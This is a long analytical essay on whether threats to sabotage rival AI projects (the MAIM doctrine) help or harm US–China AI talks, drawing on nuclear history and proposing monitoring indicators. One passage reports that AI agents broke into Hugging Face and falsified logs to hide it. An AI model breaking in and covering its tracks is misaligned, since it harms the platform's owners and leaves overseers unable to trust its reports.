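Public statements often have several audiences. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A day later he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but he gave no details. The first remark may have been meant for American companies and the second for voters who had just dealt his party heavy losses, or both may have been sincere. CAMEO has no code for the intended audience, so a researcher would have to add one.

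Headlines can report stronger threats than the articles under them. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* quotes only the Foreign Ministry, which had spoken of "necessary steps". The headline happened to be accurate, because the Commerce Ministry did threaten countermeasures, but a program trained on headlines would learn to treat "necessary steps" as a threat of countermeasures.

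Changes in vocabulary can create false trends in the data. The Trump administration now says "super intelligence", or SI, for what nearly everyone else calls AI, and the press release on the chip rule uses the new term throughout. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss the release, making American officials appear to be losing interest in the subject. A search for "superintelligence", meant to find warnings about AI that far surpasses people, would wrongly include the release if it also accepted the two-word spelling. The VOA article uses both meanings because it quotes an essay on machines far more capable than humans by Alexandr Wang, co-author of the MAIM paper and now Meta's chief AI officer. The Chinese list kept the old term. Researchers should treat "AI" and "SI" as the same word when measuring how often officials discuss the technology, and have people read the passages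 when the meaning matters.

Event data that treat each country as one actor record every American agency and official as "the United States", which hides their different roles and positions. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule. Bessent runs the Treasury, leads the American side of the AI dialogue and is the source for the understanding on military AI. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department issued the rule, favoured selling chips to China.

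### What two months of events cannot show

The United States tightened its chip controls on 16 November, and by 20 November it had held a friendly summit and reached a new understanding. This sequence is weak evidence that pressure works. The leaders had planned to meet in Shenzhen since at least September, when they also scheduled the next AI exchange, so much of the cooperation would probably have happened without the rule. It is equally possible that the rule prevented a better result, such as a written text on military AI.

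The period also ends on 21 November, which is too early to show whether China carried out its threat. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, and the wider trade truce on 10 January 2027. Any retaliation might come when one of these expires.

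Nine weeks are far too few for vector autoregression. A model of three countries, like Goldstein and Freeman's, has six series, one for each country's behaviour towards each of the others. If each equation uses the previous two weeks of every series, it has 13 coefficients to estimate, more than there are weeks. Even a simple correlation of 0.2 between one government's behaviour and the other's a week later would take about 194 weeks of data, or nearly four years, to detect with 80 per cent probability.

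Researchers would learn little about MAIM even from a longer series of this kind, because chip controls deny a rival some computing power, whereas sabotage would damage a project it already has. A threat of sabotage, like a threat of air strikes, would also give China a reason to keep inspectors out. To study that threat, researchers would need a record of statements about sabotaging AI projects, and none of the five events in this example is such a statement.

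## How far nuclear-era evidence applies to AI

Researchers have no record yet of how governments respond to threats of sabotage against AI projects, so they have to borrow evidence from nuclear weapons and sanctions. The usefulness of that evidence depends on its *external validity*, or how far a finding from one set of cases holds for another. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) explain this concept and observe that social scientists often invoke it as an ideal but rarely test it rigorously.

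### What has to match

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, divide the problem of generalizing into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Here these are the states, the threat, the stage of agreement and the setting. Miller's finding that sanctions laws kept dependent states from starting nuclear programmes comes from a case very different from MAIM. The states he studied were mostly American clients, whereas MAIM concerns the United States and China. Those states risked losing trade and aid, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage. Miller measured whether a country pursued a bomb, but the question for AI is whether rivals will accept limits and inspections. In the setting he studied, both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

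A finding can still be useful despite differences like these. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, work out when a researcher may transfer a causal effect from one population to another. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what, marks every point where the two populations differ, and applies a set of rules to determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the new population. A difference matters only if it changes something the effect works through. Uranium is a metal and an AI model is a computer file, but this difference affects a threat only by changing things such as what a rival can see or destroy.

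In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common some trait is, and the researcher reweights the old results:

effect in the new setting = sum over all traits of (effect in cases with that trait × share of new cases with that trait)

The average effect of threats in nuclear cases can have the wrong sign for AI. Suppose threats raise the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points when the target depends on the state making them, and lower it by 10 points otherwise. If 80 per cent of the nuclear cases involve dependent targets, the average effect is (0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × −10), a gain of 14 points. Neither the United States nor China is the other's client, so the predicted effect for AI is a loss of 10 points.

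Reweighting needs enough independent targets to estimate that loss, and the nuclear record has few. Reweighting also keeps any bias in the original estimate. Egami and Hartman offer the more modest goal of establishing only whether the direction of an effect carries over. That would be enough for a government deciding whether to threaten at all.

### Near-equals

In most of the nuclear cases, a strong state threatened a weaker one, often its own ally. A threat against a near-equal is less believable because the near-equal can hit back. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and so never carry out their threat.

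The ability to hit back also makes assurances more believable, because a state that breaks its promise can expect retaliation. In the compliance inequality, (p − q)L > c, both p and q fall. The value of c, what a state gives up by complying, could be very large if leaders think superintelligence would decide who dominates the world. Threats between near-equals should therefore win fewer one-sided concessions than the nuclear record suggests, but they may do less damage to balanced agreements, in which each side can punish the other for cheating.

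### What a rival can see

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and count missiles, but no comparable instrument can show what harm an AI system might do. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a neutron detector that inspectors used to enforce the 1987 missile treaty by distinguishing banned SS-20s from outwardly identical SS-25s.

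Chips and data centres can be counted, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that they are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less hardware than its American competitors. American officials might also make the opposite mistake and conclude that China was racing for superintelligence when it was stockpiling chips for a national cloud service.

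Suppose a state sabotages every project it believes is forbidden. Then p is the chance that it spots a forbidden project, and q is the chance that it mistakes a permitted project for a forbidden one. Poor visibility lowers p and raises q, and both changes weaken the threat. In the earlier numerical example, raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 was enough by itself to make the rival defy the threat. Even if the state sincerely promises to spare permitted projects, the rival has to allow for its errors.

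### Private companies

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead in AI. The reliability of an American promise to respect a limit therefore depends on how well Washington can control its companies. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, and a violation by one company could bring an attack on all of them. Chinese companies must assist their government when asked, so Beijing may find it easier to keep such a promise, although foreigners will have more difficulty checking that it has.

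This difference probably matters more for maintaining limits than for opening talks, which governments can do on their own. It could also make threats more effective, because investors who fear sabotage may withhold money from a project even if their government is willing to take the risk.

### Civilian and military uses

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied when states can check limits on technology with both civilian and military uses. An agreement needs more inspection when the two uses are harder to tell apart, and inspectors will learn more secrets when the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology more widely. Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 military technologies on these two factors.

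| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to checking limits | Warships: states check from a distance or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

An enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's army. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. It also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany had no secret bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

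Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the bottom right of the table, where they think inspections would reveal too much for states to accept. Their best evidence is the failure of talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The same two governments agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1979 and signed the intermediate-range missile treaty in 1987, so their hostility alone does not explain the failure.

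However, the category contains only five technologies, and one of them, biotechnology, has a treaty, although states cannot properly verify it. A technology can also change category. In the early 1960s Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not, so American analysts could tell them apart. Governments could try something similar with AI by confining the largest training runs to dedicated sites, which would be easier to inspect than AI in general. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

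Inspectors who enter a data centre that serves hospitals, banks and the army learn about targets in all three, and threats of sabotage make that knowledge more dangerous to the inspected state. If threats of attack make states refuse nuclear inspectors, as Coe and Vaynman's model implies, the effect should be larger for AI.

### Speed

AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology did. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that this task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by others are closer to four months. Iran's interim and full nuclear agreements were 20 months apart. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow to 32 times its starting value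 during a negotiation of that duration.

Fast progress in AI gives a government less time to negotiate and more reason to attack early. Bas and Coe found that deals come when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or nearly complete. That finding is harder to apply to a fast-moving AI project, which might pass from one stage to the other before diplomats agree on an agenda.

### The argument over MAIM

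Critics of MAIM argue that these differences would make its threats ineffective or dangerous. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument in detail and sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Deterrence requires a red line that a state cannot get around, that its rival can monitor, and that both understand. The rival must be able and willing to act, the harm must outweigh what the state would gain, and the state's leaders must respond to costs and benefits.

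Abecassis thinks MAIM's main red line, an intelligence recursion, comes too late, since some people expect a recursion to finish before a rival could identify it and respond. Progress towards it is also gradual, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They add that red lines can be vague, because nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though Washington has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation. The comparison is weak because everyone would notice a blackout, but outsiders might not be able to tell a recursion from ordinary research.

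Abecassis's most serious objection is to the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* to demand inspections by threatening sabotage. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, and it needs the inspections to see it. Abecassis suggests that it might have to threaten other assets instead, which states would have good reason to resist as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage to provide enough information at first, with formal verification added later. This could work if spying reveals enough to make the first threats believable. Arnold doubts that it would, and warns that spies sent to monitor a rival's project could also steal its secrets, giving the rival another reason to shut them out.

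Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. Abecassis adds that developers can go back to the last undamaged copy of a model. He reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both but never halted either, though he says he has seen few such games. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and that security at most laboratories is poor.

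Sabotage that only delays projects could still help negotiations. Two states that keep slowing each other at great expense could save money by agreeing to go slowly. Each would still need a way to check that the other was keeping to the agreement, and the sabotage would make each less willing to open its data centres to inspection.

The disagreement about stability is harder to settle. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear attacks based on poor intelligence, and Arnold describes how each side might strike first because it expected the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would reduce the dangers by making each side's responses more predictable. Testing this would require comparing a race with announced threats to the same race without them, and neither side of the debate has such evidence.

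Wildeford and Delaney also object that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as easily visible attacks and assured retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a preventive scheme does not need retaliation, but preventive attacks have a worse record on arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms agreements while deterring each other with threats of retaliation. Iraq, however, hid its nuclear programme after Israel bombed Osirak, and Iran closed its main sites to inspectors after the 2025 strikes.

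Abecassis would set the red lines earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier to monitor than recursive self-improvement, and the nuclear evidence would apply better to them. But the earlier red lines would also stop much more AI development, including work that threatens nobody.

### American plans against China's bomb

The closest historical parallel between major powers comes from 1963 and 1964, when the United States considered preventing China from getting the bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the episode from declassified documents. Mao Zedong had ordered the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. A second crisis in 1958, and American nuclear weapons on Taiwan, convinced him that he had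 been right to do so. American pressure therefore probably strengthened the programme that the United States later wanted to stop.

In January 1963 President John F. Kennedy thought the United States should be ready to act unless China agreed to give up its nuclear work. His adviser Averell Harriman proposed that Washington and Moscow jointly compel China to stop, threatening its facilities if necessary. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, described options ranging from propaganda to a nuclear strike, and possible incentives such as trade and food aid. General Curtis LeMay distinguished between signing an agreement and complying with it. His covering memo called overt force "unrealistic", partly because China might sign a test ban under pressure and then break it.

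Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned an "accidental drop" on Chinese facilities in his diary entry for 21 June 1963. The official edition of American diplomatic papers omitted the passage, according to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). In July Harriman raised China's programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested and said that a bomb would make China more restrained. American officials then studied commando raids from Taiwan and planned air strikes. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later dismissed all this as talk, but in 1964 he had written "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

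The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation, and the Soviet Union still would not help. By then Robert Johnson, a State Department official, had also questioned whether the threat was serious enough to justify force. His study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia and that American policies towards China "require no change", as quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Mazarr and Wildeford similarly question the premise that superintelligence would lead to world domination. Governments should examine that premise before making threats based on it.

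The episode also shows that a government can badly misjudge a rival's project. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and thought they had found the reactor for it at Baotou. They believed the uranium plant at Lanzhou was too small to make weapons material, but it was months from producing enough for a bomb, and China's first bomb used uranium. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact. Nuclear programmes were thus sometimes nearly as hard to assess as AI projects are now, which makes one of the differences between them smaller.

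But the episode cannot show whether a threat would have brought China to an agreement, because the United States never gave it an explicit ultimatum. Kennedy said publicly in August 1963 that he wanted to take steps against the programme, and a well-connected columnist wrote that Kennedy had decided in principle to stop it. China may have noticed these hints, but they contained no demand it could accept or refuse. The episode also does not show that restraint produces limits, since China rejected the test ban and built its arsenal.

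Robert Johnson's reassurance also depended on a large imbalance, because American forces could strike China but China could not strike the United States. China now can, and the two countries are much more evenly matched in AI. Kennedy's diplomacy with Moscow may be more relevant. To win Soviet help against China, he considered giving up the same planned NATO nuclear force that, in Miller's account, stood in the way of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

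### Which findings carry over

The grades below apply to a threat by the United States or China to sabotage the other's AI projects.

| Finding | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Targets resist when they doubt that compliance will spare them (bargaining models, Pauly's cases, Cebul and colleagues' experiment) | Likely | Every threatened state has to ask this, and mistaken sabotage would add to the doubt |
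| Threats of attack make inspections harder to accept (Coe and Vaynman, Iraq) | Likely | AI inspections would reveal more targets than nuclear ones |
| Records of threats omit many successes and failures (Fearon, Drezner) | Likely | Secret sabotage would hide even more cases |
| Rivals return cooperation and hostility in kind (event data) | Likely, for public acts | The studies include the United States and China, but covert acts leave no public record |
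| Rivals can agree on limits while threatening each other (the 1987 missile treaty) | Doubtful | The two sides were near-equals, but missiles are much easier to count than progress in AI |
| Bombing a programme drives it into hiding (Osirak) | Doubtful | Large data centres are hard to hide, though research on algorithms is not |
| Threats harden public opinion (survey experiments) | Doubtful | Some respondents were American or Chinese, but the disputes concerned territory, currency and trade |
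| Costlier penalties work better (statistics on sanctions) | Doubtful | Many sanctions disputes are minor, and leaders may value AI more than anything a penalty could cost them |
| Standing threats deter states from starting a programme (Miller) | Unlikely | The threat worked on states that relied on American trade, aid or troops, and both countries already have AI programmes |
| Overall success rates, such as Pauly's 71 per cent | Unlikely | The rates come mainly from strong states threatening weaker ones, and count concessions that did not last |
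| Estimates of what sanctions cost Iran (synthetic control) | Unlikely | China's economy is far larger, and the estimates do not measure willingness to negotiate |

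## Early indicators that threats against AI projects help or harm talks

The nuclear record offers only rough guidance on AI, and it may take years to learn whether rivals keep to any limits they sign. A government that threatens a rival's AI projects would want to know within months whether the threat is ruining the talks. It could watch for *indicators*, observable events that suggest the likely outcome in advance. American intelligence agencies began listing indicators in about 1948, when they wrote down the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war.

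### What makes an indicator useful

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, calls evidence *diagnostic* when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. The likelihood ratios in the Libyan case measured this. A high temperature, for example, shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives an invented example about whether Iraq would retaliate after American forces bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements have no diagnostic value, because he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. Longer radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something.

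A foreign ministry's declaration that its country will never negotiate under pressure is weak evidence that a threat has harmed talks, because governments say this whether or not they intend to negotiate.

An indicator of how talks are going should appear early, be visible from outside and be hard to fake, but these requirements conflict. Attending a meeting is quick and public, but a government can attend in order to stall. Letting foreign engineers into a data centre is much harder to fake, but it would happen late, if at all.

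Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in warning of attacks from 1949 to 1980, had modest expectations of indicator lists. In *Anticipating Surprise*, an abridgement of her classified textbooks from the 1970s, Grabo (2002) says that even a major crisis may produce only a small fraction of the events on a list, that intelligence agencies will see only some of those, and that ticking off items has never produced a warning. Political signs are especially ambiguous, because long leadership meetings and tighter police controls may precede a war or be a response to unrest at home. Some military preparations are much clearer. An army that sends interpreters and prisoner-interrogation teams to its front-line units is probably about to attack.

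Willingness to negotiate is a political matter, so most of its signs will be of the ambiguous kind.

### Nine candidates

In the table, a threat helps talks if it makes the target more willing to negotiate limits and accept checks than it would have been without the threat, and harms them if it makes the target less willing. The delays are rough guesses about how long after a threat each sign would appear.

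| Indicator | If threats help | If threats harm | Main confounder | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next scheduled round of talks | The target attends on time or asks to meet sooner | The target postpones or cancels | Quarrels over trade or Taiwan | Days to weeks |
| Technical staff | Engineers join the diplomats | The target sends only diplomats | The agenda may not need engineers | Weeks to months |
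| Inspection | The target discusses which sites inspectors could enter | It refuses to discuss access, especially to sites worth attacking | Nobody has agreed on how to inspect AI | Months |
| Requests for assurances | The target offers specific limits in return for a promise of no sabotage | It demands that the rival withdraw the threat before any talks | Either demand may be a bargaining tactic | Weeks |
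| Incident channel | The target keeps reporting accidents | Its reports stop while accidents continue | The number of accidents changes | Days to months |
| Dispersal of data centres | The target declares its new sites | It moves computing to undeclared sites | Cheap land and electricity | One to three years |
| Hardening of data centres | The target offers to limit fortification by agreement | It fortifies sites and closes them to visitors | Ordinary security concerns | Months to years |
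| Publication | Researchers keep publishing at the usual rate | Papers useful to an attacker dry up | Commercial secrecy | Three to twelve months |
| State control of laboratories | New rules let the government open sites to inspectors | New rules forbid contact with foreigners | The race for better AI | Months to years |

Intelligence agencies once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs. Grabo explains that most lists dropped the distinction because it misled analysts. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May, whereas the Soviet Union took only days to prepare to suppress the Hungarian revolt of 1956. The last column can therefore help readers decide when to look for a sign, but one that arrives early or late should still count.

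The inspection row also calls for caution because, even without a threat, talks about inspection may fail for lack of an accepted way to check AI systems. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and recommend *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The incident channel is one such measure. Its use would be an earlier sign than a discussion of inspection, but a weaker one, because a government may report accidents to a rival without ever intending to sign an agreement with it.

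A lack of reports through the channel would also be hard to interpret. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Until they do, a lack of reports may only mean that officials have nothing to send. Once the rules exist, a monitor should compare the number of reports with the number of incidents known from other sources.

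### Why bunkers and secrecy are ambiguous

Thicker walls at a data centre do not by themselves show that threats have harmed talks, because the owner may be worried about thieves, terrorists or its own software. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA, citing a Reuters report. An incident like that would give laboratories reason to tighten security and governments reason to supervise them more closely, even without threats from a foreign rival.

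Some protective steps follow the advice of MAIM's supporters. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people, and guarding AI models against terrorists. A state that moved its computing to a desert and screened its staff could be preparing for a stable standoff. The paper objects to fortification, however, estimating that building underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could push a project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

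Burying a data centre deep underground is a clearer sign than a new fence that the target fears a physical attack, because burial is very expensive and does little to stop hackers. However, we would expect that fear whether threats help or harm talks. An offer from the target to limit its bunkers would be more informative. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests formal understandings against fortifying data centres, and a threatened state that proposed one would provide good evidence that threats help.

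Closer state control is ambiguous in the same way. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved in AI as it gains economic and military importance, and in one of their scenarios an American national project races for global control. Either development could happen without a foreign threat. Cooperation also requires some state control, as Triolo's point about reporting rules shows. The monitor should therefore check what the new rules require as well as how many there are.

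If a country's researchers publish less, comparing papers on different topics would help show whether fear of sabotage is the cause. Such fear should reduce the number of papers on the layout, cooling and power supply of data centres more than the number on, say, how well models translate poetry. If both fall equally, commercial secrecy is the more likely explanation.

Experts can interpret the same preparations in opposite ways. In the summer of 1968, some American analysts thought it would be irrational for the Soviet Union to invade Czechoslovakia, so they tended to interpret its troop movements as pressure. Others believed the Soviet Union would do anything to keep control of the country, and saw preparations for an invasion. Grabo stresses that such beliefs influence which facts analysts report as well as how they interpret them. For the same reason, a supporter and a critic of MAIM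 will probably disagree about what a new bunker means, unless they have written down beforehand how they would interpret one.

### How much one sign should change a forecast

Writing it down means giving each sign a probability under each hypothesis. Take a monitor who starts with even odds between help and harm. She judges that the target would postpone the next round of talks with probability 0.5 if threats harm, and 0.25 if they help. The target postpones. The odds of harm become

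1 × (0.5 / 0.25) = 2, or two to one

so the probability of harm rises from a half to two thirds. If the round takes place on time, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.75 and the probability of harm falls to 40 per cent. A monitor who updates on postponements but ignores meetings that go ahead will drift towards finding harm even if there is none. Heuer likewise advises analysts to ask what they should be seeing under each hypothesis, and to treat its absence as evidence.

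The result also depends on including the right hypotheses. Threats may make no difference to the talks. If that possibility has the same starting probability as the other two, one third each, and 35 per cent of rounds are postponed for unrelated reasons, a postponement raises the probability of harm only to 45 per cent and leaves a 32 per cent chance that the threat made no difference.

Ordinary security concerns weaken the evidence from hardening in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose that fear of a threat would lead a state to harden its data centres with probability 0.5 if threats harm and 0.25 if they help. If nothing else caused hardening, seeing it would raise the probability of harm to two thirds, as a postponement does. Now add a 60 per cent chance that the state would harden them anyway, because of thieves or accidents. The chance of seeing hardening becomes

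1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 if threats harm

1 − (0.4 × 0.75) = 0.7 if they help

The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.14, and the probability of harm rises only to 53 per cent.

A more common mistake is to count one decision several times. After a threat, the target postpones a round, its engineers stay at home and nobody discusses inspection. If the monitor gives each event a ratio of two to one and multiplies them, she gets eight to one, or 89 per cent. But engineers cannot attend a meeting that isn't happening, and nobody can discuss inspection there either. The correct rule for two signs, A and B, is

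P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

calculated separately under each hypothesis. If the engineers were certain to stay at home once the round was off, their absence adds nothing and the probability stays at 67 per cent. If they might have travelled for a separate workshop, their absence could be slightly informative. With a probability of 0.9 under harm and 0.8 under help, it raises the figure to 69 per cent. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides from an American consultancy, accordingly tells analysts to check their lists for redundant items, and to drop those that point to several futures at once.

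### Forecasts with and without a threat

A monitor can also ask people to forecast the outcome of the talks before anyone makes a threat. In *conditional forecasting*, a forecaster estimates how likely an outcome is if some event happens, and how likely it is if the event doesn't. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that the United States and China will agree to inspect each other's data centres by the end of 2029 if either publicly threatens sabotage in 2027, and the chance if neither does.

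The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested a way of finding good questions to ask. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of prediction. The interviewers asked each of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which earlier events would substantially change that estimate. Arranged in order, the events form a tree whose branches show how the estimate would change depending on whether each event happens. Each event had to have at least a 10 per cent chance of happening, in some cases only if an earlier event in the tree had already happened.

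The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how each would turn out and how much either answer would change their minds about extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is high only if the answer is uncertain and would matter.

A simple measure of an indicator's value is how much checking it changes belief on average. In the earlier example, checking for a postponement changes the probability that threats harm talks by an average of 12.5 percentage points. A visit by inspectors within six months would be far more revealing, but its probability is only 4 per cent if threats help and 0.5 per cent if they harm. A visit would cut the probability of harm from 50 to 11 per cent, yet the average change is under two points because the visit would almost certainly not happen.

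McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But even the best question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths that governments failed to deal with, scored only about 6 per cent of the maximum, and the best popular question scored 0.3 per cent. There were few raters, and they were predicting how they would change their minds, which people may do badly. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened ten of the questions to public forecasts.

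The method would suit the dispute over MAIM because it makes people say in advance what would change their minds. An interviewer could ask Hendrycks, Khoja, Mazarr and Wildeford to name events in the first year after a threat that would make them more or less confident in their positions. An event that both supporters and critics chose would rank first among the indicators. They might choose different events, since in FRI's small sample the superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts preferred questions about what AI could do and whether it was under control.

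A conditional forecast does not measure the effect of a threat. For example, relations between two rivals might be equally likely to be tense or calm. A government has a 40 per cent chance of making a threat when relations are tense and a 10 per cent chance when they are calm. The chance of an agreement is 10 per cent when relations are tense and 40 per cent when they are calm, whether or not anyone makes a threat.

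| | Chance that relations are tense | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| If a government makes a threat | 80% | 16% |
| If no government does | 40% | 28% |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would report a gap of 12 points even though the threat has no effect. The threat is only a sign that relations are tense. In the AI case, it might also be a sign that a rival's project has made alarming progress. Asking separately about tense and calm relations would remove the gap in this example, but real forecasters would have to guess what else a threat might reveal. The forecasts also can't be fully checked, because once a government has made a threat, nobody will find out whether the forecast for a world without one was right.

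### A monitoring plan

Before any threat occurs, the monitor should state separate hypotheses for each stage of agreement, define what counts as a threat, and decide how to treat leaks and anonymous briefings. A threat might be, for example, a government's public statement that it will damage or disable another state's AI projects under some condition.

It is better to settle definitions before the event, because agreeing on them takes longer than people expect. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a planning session at which American officers all agreed that they should define an unmistakable sign of approaching war. They then disputed each definition proposed, and after 90 minutes the argument was still growing more bitter. A threshold for postponement might be that a round with an announced date does not begin within 30 days of that date. A threshold for the incident channel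 might be that a government fails to report two incidents that meet the agreed standard.

The monitor should also set review dates in advance, since the verdict on pressure against Iran changed several times depending on the year chosen. Reviews 30 days, six months and two years after a threat would match most of the delays in the table. Between reviews, the monitor should keep a chronology. Grabo considered this the most useful tool in warning work, and insisted on dating each entry by when the event occurred, not when the report arrived. She also included her own side's actions, which might explain what the adversary did next.

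The people who judge the talks should not know about the threats. One team could date the threats while another codes accounts of meetings, with every reference to the threats removed and accounts from quieter months mixed in. A threat to bomb data centres would be hard to hide from anyone who reads the news, so the coders should guess, after each account, whether it came before or after a threat. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should report this with their results.

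Parallel talks between the same governments on another subject would serve as a rough control. If a round of AI talks is postponed after a threat against AI projects while trade talks continue as planned, a general quarrel is a less likely explanation for the postponement.

Finally, the monitor should publish a forecast before every scheduled event and the result afterwards, even when the forecast was wrong. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. An 80 per cent forecast for a round of talks that the target then postponed would score 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50 per cent forecast always scores. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into plain successes and failures. A good record would also show whether the monitor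 overlooked an event, saw it too late or misread it, because each mistake needs a different remedy.

Publishing everything in advance could let governments manipulate the results. Pherson Associates warn that targets learn which indicators analysts are using and adapt to them. A government that knew a monitor was counting engineers could send more of them. The monitor could instead publish the hypotheses and review dates at the start, deposit the exact thresholds with an archive, and release them after each review. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed the thresholds, and governments would have had less chance to adjust their behavior to meet them.

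### The autumn of 2026 as a baseline

The plan needs a threat as its starting point, and none of the autumn 2026 events coded earlier is a threat to sabotage AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses such threats at length, but three private citizens wrote it. A full search would go back before September and cover military doctrine, testimony to legislatures, state media and governments other than the US and China. Unless that search finds an open threat of sabotage, there is no effect to measure yet, and neither progress nor trouble in the US–China dialogue is evidence about MAIM.

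Researchers can still use the months before a threat to measure how often talks slip for other reasons. Trump and Xi held their September summit in Washington and met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, as planned, three days after the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. The baseline can begin with this meeting, which went ahead despite a serious dispute. The next round of the AI dialogue shows why the threshold for a delay matters. After the September summit, VOA expected the round during or around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, the White House had promised it by November, and a later report gave the date as 27 November. A coder who set the deadline at the Shenzhen summit would have recorded a delay, while one who set it at the end of November would have waited for the 27th.

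The monitor also needs a standard for judging what the round achieves. Experts told VOA that even an exchange of information on recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would be a success. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations would allow. If he is right, talks about inspection would be unlikely with or without a threat, so their absence afterwards would be very weak evidence about the threat's effect.

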